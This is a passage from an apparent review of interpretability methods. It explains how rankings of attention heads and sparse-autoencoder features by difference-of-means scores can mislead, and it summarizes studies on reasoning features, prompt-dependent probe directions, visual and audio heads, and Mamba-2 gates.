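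The choice of replacement matters too, although a low overlap can exaggerate the disagreement. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on a task about comparing years, replacing activations with averages selected 28 connections, and replacing them with activations from another prompt selected 16. The overlap was 0.571, or 16/28, so the smaller selection lay entirely inside the larger one. Taking the median effect across prompts instead of the sum changed the selection much more. It selected ten connections, only three of which were among the 28.

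The model may also use a head even if removing it has only a small effect. *HydraHead* notes that removing one head can cause a backup head to take over, so the measured effect understates the head's normal role. The paper therefore relies more on the selected group as a whole than on the exact rank of each head. Removing several high-ranked heads together can reveal this redundancy, provided the researcher compares the effect with that of removing equally large groups of heads from the same layers.

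### Moving a head's output to another prompt

Ablating a head can show that it matters without showing what it contributes. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested this in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using short questions about arithmetic, dates, times and similar topics. If a head carries the instruction to add, copying its output from an addition question into a subtraction question should push the model towards adding.

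One set of five heads in Qwen2.5-7B looked promising. Removing them lowered the log-probability of correct answers about adding and subtracting times by 1.875 nats, and lowered it by no more than 0.486 nats for any other kind of question. A simple classifier could identify the kind of question from the heads' outputs. After removing the leading head, Quirke restored its normal output while the model processed the question, which reversed 82% of the damage.

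Copying that head's output from an addition question into a subtraction question raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209 nats, but copying its output from another subtraction question raised it by 1.338 nats. The effect therefore had nothing to do with addition, and the head was carrying something general about the question. Without the second test, the first result would have looked like a successful transfer.

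Quirke reports eight heads or groups of heads for which restoring the normal output during the question largely repaired the damage. All eight failed the transfer test, with effects that were close to zero, in the wrong direction or no larger than those in the controls. The full test covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and question type.

These failures don't prove that the heads carry no instruction. Quirke checked a similar intervention by adding a direction known to encode a task in Qwen. Success rose from 26.7% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but stayed at zero when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. The subtraction questions also contained an explicit instruction, which may outweigh the effect of a single head. In a small model trained for the purpose, a similar intervention did override an explicit instruction, raising success from 4% to 94%,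 but only in one of three training runs.

If the transfer fails, the head can therefore stay in the ranking, but with a more cautious description. The researcher can still say that the model needs the head on these prompts, but not that the head carries the information that distinguishes the two sets.

### Heads A and B

Suppose the two sets in the running example are harmful and harmless requests, and the model's score for refusing is 6 logits higher on the harmful ones. Head A supplies 0.2% of the difference along the shared direction, and head B supplies 20%. If behaviour changes in proportion to the projection, replacing A's output with its average should narrow this 6-logit gap by 0.012 logits, and doing the same for B should narrow it by 1.2. The researcher decides in advance to ignore any effect smaller than 1% of the gap, or 0.06 logits.

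Head B stays in the ranking if replacing it narrows the gap by clearly more than 0.06 logits, and by more than replacing other heads in its layer does. If the effect's standard deviation across prompts is half its mean, as in GPT-2 small, an effect of 1.2 logits has a standard error of about 0.04 with 100 held-out prompts per set. The comparison with other heads is less precise because B's layer has only 31 others. Even if replacing B has the largest effect, the p-value is 1/32, or about 0.031. Including the layers on either side would lower the minimum p-value to 1/96, or about 0.01.

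Replacing B should also have a much smaller effect on a control task, such as answering factual questions. If it damages those answers just as much, B matters to the model in general, and its place in a ranking for refusal is misleading. If replacing B has no effect at all, the researcher can remove the other top heads twice, once with B left in place and once with B removed too. If the two results are the same, B drops out of the ranking.

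Head A drops out despite its d of 5 if its effect is near the predicted 0.012 logits. Rounding could hide an effect this small on any one prompt, because neighbouring bfloat16 values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart.

If replacing A instead narrows the gap by 0.5 logits, about 40 times the prediction, the researcher can then replace only the part of A's output that lies along the shared direction. If most of the effect remains, later layers must be unusually sensitive to A's small contribution along that direction, and A keeps its place in the ranking. If the effect disappears, it came from the rest of A's output. A would then belong on a list of heads that affect refusal, but not because of its score along this direction.

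To claim that B carries the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, the researcher would also have to copy B's output from a harmful request into the model's run on a harmless one. This should make the model more likely to refuse than copying B's output from another harmless request does.

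## Reported cases of components that were wrongly singled out

Few published studies rank components along a difference-of-means direction and then show that the ranking was misleading. Tiwari and colleagues probably come closest, having found that most features aligned with a truth direction had little effect on the output. The best-documented cases use related scores: Cohen's d in two studies, a raw difference in means in one, and measures of attention in two. The attention scores don't involve a difference of means, but the same mistakes could affect a ranking that does.

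### Reasoning features that respond to wording

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* ranks sparse-autoencoder features by Cohen's d. The researchers compared 1,000 passages of step-by-step reasoning with 1,000 passages of ordinary web text, each at most 64 tokens long. For each feature, they took the highest activation in each passage and computed d between the two sets. They kept the top 100 features, whose average d ranged from 0.675 to 1.043. Other researchers had interpreted features chosen this way as representing reasoning.

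Chance does not explain values of d this high. The researchers did not fit the features to the labels, so only the selection of the top 100 could inflate d. With 1,000 passages per set and no true difference, the 100 highest of 16,384 values of d would average about 0.13. The selected features also had to pass a rank-based significance test with a Bonferroni correction.

These components would also have passed a permutation test, because shuffling the labels removes a difference in wording along with any difference in reasoning. Testing on held-out passages would not have excluded them either, because there too, words such as "wait" and "let" are more common in step-by-step reasoning than in web text.

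To separate wording from reasoning, the researchers identified the tokens that most activated each feature and inserted a few of them into web text, typically three in a 64-token passage. They tried eight ways of inserting them and kept the one with the largest effect. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, 45% to 90% of the features responded with a d of at least 0.2, which includes small effects, and 23% to 66% responded with a d of at least 0.8. In three further models, 43% to 83% of features responded, and the effects in the two Gemma 2 models were mostly small.

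Keeping the best of eight methods adds little to these figures, because with 500 passages in each condition, chance would lift fewer than 1% of unresponsive features above 0.2. A more serious problem is that the researchers compared the altered passages with unaltered ones, not with passages that had random tokens inserted, so some of the increase could come from disrupting the text.

The researchers also report that, in one layer of Gemma-3-12B, inserting tokens raised the average activation size from 416.5 to 549.8, close to the 558.3 for real reasoning. But a few very active features dominate this average. The median rose only from 26.2 to 68.5, less than half of the 144.2 for real reasoning.

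The rankings also gave reason for doubt because they differed between the researchers' two collections of reasoning, one on mathematics problems and one on general questions. In the Gemma 3 models, the two top-100 lists shared only 11 to 32 features. Fewer than one would be expected by chance, so the overlap is real, but a feature that represented reasoning in general should appear on both lists.

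### The counterexample tests and their limits

The researchers tested up to 20 features in each configuration that did not respond to inserted tokens against a strict definition of a genuine reasoning feature. Such a feature must be more active on reasoning than on other text, not respond to text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, and stay active when the reasoning is paraphrased.

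Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, proposed a description of what each feature detects and wrote texts to test it. A false positive was a text without reasoning on which the feature's activation exceeded half of its maximum on the original reasoning passages. A false negative was a paraphrase of a reasoning passage on which the activation fell below 5% of that maximum. Gemini made five attempts at each kind per round for up to ten rounds, stopping early once it had found three of each. In the main experiments, none of the 248 features met the definition, and Gemini rejected 236 of them with high confidence.

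One feature in Gemma-3-4B was active in a solution that divides 17 sweets between two children. It was also active in first-person instructions for assembling a bookshelf, but not in a paraphrase of the division problem that avoided the first person. The researchers concluded that it detects a style of announcing one's next step.

The paraphrase is better evidence than the bookshelf example, because working out which board goes at the bottom is arguably reasoning, and a reasoning feature might correctly activate on it. The paraphrase still leaves some doubt. In the original, the writer gets 8.5 and then realizes that half a sweet is not an option. The paraphrase goes straight to whole numbers, so a feature for self-correction would also have become inactive.

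Fifty attempts would probably turn up three exceptions to almost any feature, and the researchers did not try the procedure on a feature they already knew to be genuine. The result is strong evidence that no tested feature met the definition, but weaker evidence that none is related to reasoning. The researchers accept that a feature could respond to both a phrase and some aspect of reasoning, or that a model could spread reasoning over many features, and neither case would meet their definition.

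They also suggest why sparse autoencoders might favour phrases. Training penalizes activity, so an autoencoder can represent something that always lies along one direction cheaply, but something spread thinly over many directions is expensive. In their simplified model, a phrase contributes a vector of length a along one direction, and the varied content of the reasoning contributes a random vector of typical length b across m others. With a penalty of λ, the phrase keeps a length of a − λ/2. The share of the reasoning's squared length that survives is on average at most

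2φ(u)/u, where u = λ√m/(2b)

and φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. If a = b, λ = b/2 and m = 100, the phrase keeps 56% of its squared length and the reasoning at most 1.4%. The model assumes that reasoning varies equally in all m directions. A real autoencoder could learn separate features for the most common kinds of reasoning, so the calculation describes a possible cause and doesn't establish that it operates in practice.

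### A stable direction that depends on the prompt's wording

Confounded prompt sets can also produce a direction that looks extremely reliable. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examines directions that separate prompts framed as an evaluation from prompts framed as real deployment, where the task stays the same and only the text around it (the wrapper) changes. This case involves no ranking of components, but a ranking along the direction would have the same problem.

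Two directions built with the same pair of wrappers on different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. When the wrappers differed, the similarity fell to 0.3749. Only 27.3% of the variance in the directions was common to all wrappers, and most of the rest was specific to the wording of one framing or the other.

Collecting more tasks would not have exposed this problem, because the direction from a single task already had a similarity of 0.9925 to the full one. Splitting the tasks into fitting and scoring halves would not have exposed it either, because both halves use the same wrappers. The researcher has to write several versions of each framing and check that the direction and the ranking along it stay similar across them. In another collection of prompts, whose items vary in wording, the direction from one item had a similarity of only 0.138 to the full one, and the directions from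 two halves had a similarity of 0.931. This lower agreement is not necessarily a bad sign, because near-perfect agreement can result from wording that never changed.

### A real effect with the wrong explanation

A study of GPT-2 small had more mixed results. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave the model 300 prompts that require it to name the recipient of an object. It succeeded on 239 and failed on 61. They ranked all 24,576 features of a sparse autoencoder at layer 8 by Cohen's d between failures and successes. After a Holm correction, which is slightly less strict than Bonferroni's, 146 features were significant, and 105 had an absolute d above 0.8.

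An automatic labelling system had described the top feature (d = 2.93) as related to cryptographic keys. The feature was active almost only on the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys". GPT-2 small failed on 42 of these and on 19 of the other 255. An obvious explanation was that the model confuses door keys with encryption keys and fails to track the recipient.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested this explanation in three ways. When they removed the feature, the number of correct answers on the 45 prompts fell from three to two. A classifier that used the raw residual stream predicted failure as well as one that used the top 100 features, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.929 and 0.927. This comparison probably favours the features, because they seem to have been chosen using all the prompts, including those later used to test the classifier. Finally, Moghadasi and Ghaderi regenerated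 the prompts with four other random seeds, and a different feature ranked first each time.

The change in the top-ranked feature is weaker evidence than it appears. In the original run, the ten highest values of d lay between 2.66 and 2.93, each with a standard error of about 0.19, so their order could easily change. The features that ranked first in the other runs were second, third and fifth in the original list, and they may all respond to the same word. Ranking by raw difference in means would have separated these ten features much more clearly, since the top feature's difference was about eight times that of any other. The failed ablation is better evidence against the explanation, but it removed only one feature at one layer. The researchers acknowledge that several features could cause the failures together, or that the damage could occur earlier in the model.

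The effect on behaviour did hold up across the five seeds, with the model failing on 75% to 93% of the prompts about keys. Researchers usually treat the objects in this task as interchangeable, so the ranking led to a useful discovery about the benchmark even though its top feature did not explain the failures. Without the prompts about keys, only five features remained significant, partly because just 19 failures were left, which lowered statistical power.

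The top feature would have passed an ordinary permutation test, because it does predict failure. A more informative test would have shuffled the success and failure labels only among prompts with the same object. Nearly all the prompts about keys would still be labeled failures after each shuffle, so the feature's shuffled scores would stay close to 2.93 and its real score would no longer look unusual. This test can't be used for the reasoning study, because its two sets have no matching passages.

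### Visual heads and the range of random baselines

In models that read images, researchers often rank heads by how much each attends to the part of the image that a question concerns. *Gaze Heads* (2026) ranks heads this way on comic strips. With the top heads forced to attend to a chosen panel, the model described that panel 83.1% of the time. The comparison was one set of 100 other heads, drawn at random from layers 20 to 35.

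In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) checked whether heads chosen by such scores are better than random ones. They made 12 lists of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B by varying the question type, the tokens at which they measured attention and the image source. They compared each list with 20 random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer. Each test image contained four pictures, and the steering score was the probability of the correct answer when they aimed the heads at the correct picture, minus that probability when they aimed them at a wrong one.

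No list steered significantly better than its random sets. For every list, at least two of the 20 random sets did as well or better. The random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84, so comparing a list with only one of them could have made it look very effective or useless.

The heads may still be useful for steering. The intervention redirected practically all of a head's image attention, and a pilot with a weaker intervention suggested that several lists do beat random sets. Four lists also beat all 20 random sets when Kadir and Sonntag matched the random heads on image attention as well as layer.

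The results were much clearer when the researchers instead blocked each list of heads from attending to the image. They measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell and subtracted the fall for an unrelated image. The difference was 0.116 for one list and 0.126 for another, 17 to 19 standard deviations above the average for 250 random sets, which was almost zero. After correcting for 12 lists, the p-value was 0.048, the lowest possible with 250 random sets. Both lists came from attention measured at the question's tokens, using questions that name an object. Lists based on attention at the last token, as in *Gaze Heads*, were not necessary in this model.

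Rankings from two halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads. Changing the type of question reduced the overlap to a median of 55, and measuring attention at different tokens reduced it to 49. As with the wrappers, the researchers could not have told from the agreement between halves of one dataset that the result depended on how they had set up the measurement.

### Two attention scores and a cropped image

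In *Inherited Heads*, Das (2026) compared two attention scores in models that process speech. Six people speak in turn, and the model has to describe what one of them talks about. The first score, attention mass, is the share of a head's total attention that falls on that speaker's segment. The second, selectivity, is the share of the head's audio attention that falls there. Selectivity is similar to a standardized score, and attention mass to a raw one, because selectivity ignores how much attention the head pays to the audio overall.

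Das took the top 100 heads from each ranking and pushed their attention towards a chosen speaker. The chance of guessing the right speaker was 16.7%.

| Model | Heads on both lists | Success with selective heads | Success with high-mass heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 69 | 98.3% | 64.7% |
| SALMONN | 37 | 90.7% | 80.7% |
| Ultravox | 4 | 99.0% | 1.7% |

In Ultravox, intervening on the high-mass heads did worse than no intervention, which gave 8.0%. It also left 69.7% of the descriptions impossible to match to any speaker, compared with 40.0% without the intervention. Depth could account for the difference between the high-mass heads and the selective ones, because the high-mass heads were at layer 6 on average and the selective ones at layer 23. Das did not test random heads from the earlier layers and therefore does not conclude that attention mass selects the wrong heads.

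Success rates again varied widely between random sets in Ultravox, where five layer-matched sets of 29 heads ranged from 0.8% to 65.0%. In Qwen2-Audio, five random sets of 34 heads ranged only from 13.3% to 15.8%. In one comparison, the difference between the selected heads and a single random set had the wrong sign, and the sign changed after Das drew four more random sets.

Even the heads that worked could easily have been described too narrowly, as speaker-tracking heads. Das ranked the heads of related text-only models on a written version of the task, then used the heads in the same positions to steer the audio models, which succeeded on 80.8% to 95.0% of trials. The heads seem to follow whichever segment a question refers to, in text or audio.

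A preprocessing mistake can also make a ranking miss heads that exist. *Gaze Heads* reported a steering success of only 8.3% for Bunny, a vision-language model, and concluded that it had not formed such heads. Das obtained 38.3% using the original score on the same comics arranged in a strip. Cropping the strip to its centre, which removes four of the six panels entirely, lowered this to 15.8%. It also erased the signal in the ranking. Before the crop, the attention score was 1.73 times as high with the real panel labels as with shuffled ones. Afterwards, the ratios for the two scores were 0.998 and 0.987. The crop is enough to explain a failure to find the heads, but Das could not confirm that the original experiment had applied it.

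### Random heads with a cosine of 0.86

Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, selected heads in Mamba-2 by a raw difference in means. Mamba-2 carries a compressed state through the text instead of using attention, and a gate in each head controls how strongly each token changes that state. Jiang and Zhang subtracted each head's average gate activation on ordinary tokens from its average on boundary tokens, such as line breaks or the marker that starts a text. They kept heads whose difference exceeded a fixed threshold.

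In the two larger models, 27% to 35% of heads exceeded the threshold for exactly two kinds of boundary token. The gate activations of these heads at the start of a text and at line breaks had a cosine similarity of 0.89 to 0.90. This is weak evidence that the heads do the same job at both boundaries, because random sets of heads matched on number and depth reached 0.82 to 0.86, and heads that respond to three or more kinds of token reached 0.90 to 0.91.

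The gate activations are mostly positive, so their cosine similarity should be compared with a baseline above zero. If the average activations have mean m and standard deviation s across heads, and vary independently between the two kinds of token, their cosine is about m²/(m² + s²), which is 0.85 when s is 0.42m. Subtracting the mean across heads before computing the cosine would remove the similarity due to the positive mean. Removing these heads did not have the same effects as removing the heads that respond only to the start of a text, which confirmed that the similarity was a poor guide to function.

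The latter group, about 5% of the heads in the largest model, did matter. Removing it raised the prediction error just after the start of a text by 1.70 nats more than removing random heads did. But the first ranking left out other heads that also mattered. Jiang and Zhang made a second list of the same size from the heads with the highest activations, and removing those heads had an effect of 2.40 nats. The two lists shared only 13 of 254 heads, about as many as two unrelated lists would. In every combination of model and target, heads that appeared on just one list still had an effect, although which list they were on varied.

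The heads' effect on the error also did not come mainly through the gate signal used to select them. Disturbing that signal changed the error by at most 0.16 nats, while removing the same heads' output changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats.

### Errors and the checks that exposed them

The last three rows of the table cover errors described earlier, in Saha Roy's study of diagnosis codes, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's ranking of sparse-autoencoder features, and Huang's ablations of copying heads.

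| Error | Check that exposed it | Study |
|---|---|---|
| The two sets differ in wording | Insert the typical words into other text, and paraphrase the original | *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* |
| The direction depends on the wording around the task | Rebuild the direction with different wording | *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* |
| A feature predicts failure without causing it | Remove the feature | Moghadasi and Ghaderi |
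| The baseline is a single random set of heads | Draw many sets from the same layers | Kadir and Sonntag; Das |
| The ranking depends on how the researcher measures attention | Change one choice at a time and compare the lists | Kadir and Sonntag; Das |
| Preprocessing removes the relevant input | Repeat the ranking with and without the crop | Das |
| Unrelated heads already have a high cosine | Compute the cosine for matched random heads | Jiang and Zhang |
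| One list of heads passes for the whole mechanism | Make a second list with another score and remove the heads unique to each | Jiang and Zhang |
| Heads affect the output everywhere | Measure them where the model has nothing to decide | Saha Roy |
| The z-score depends on the other features in the run | Compare it with scores under shuffled labels | Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen |
| Heads also matter for an unrelated task | Repeat the ablation on a control task | Huang |
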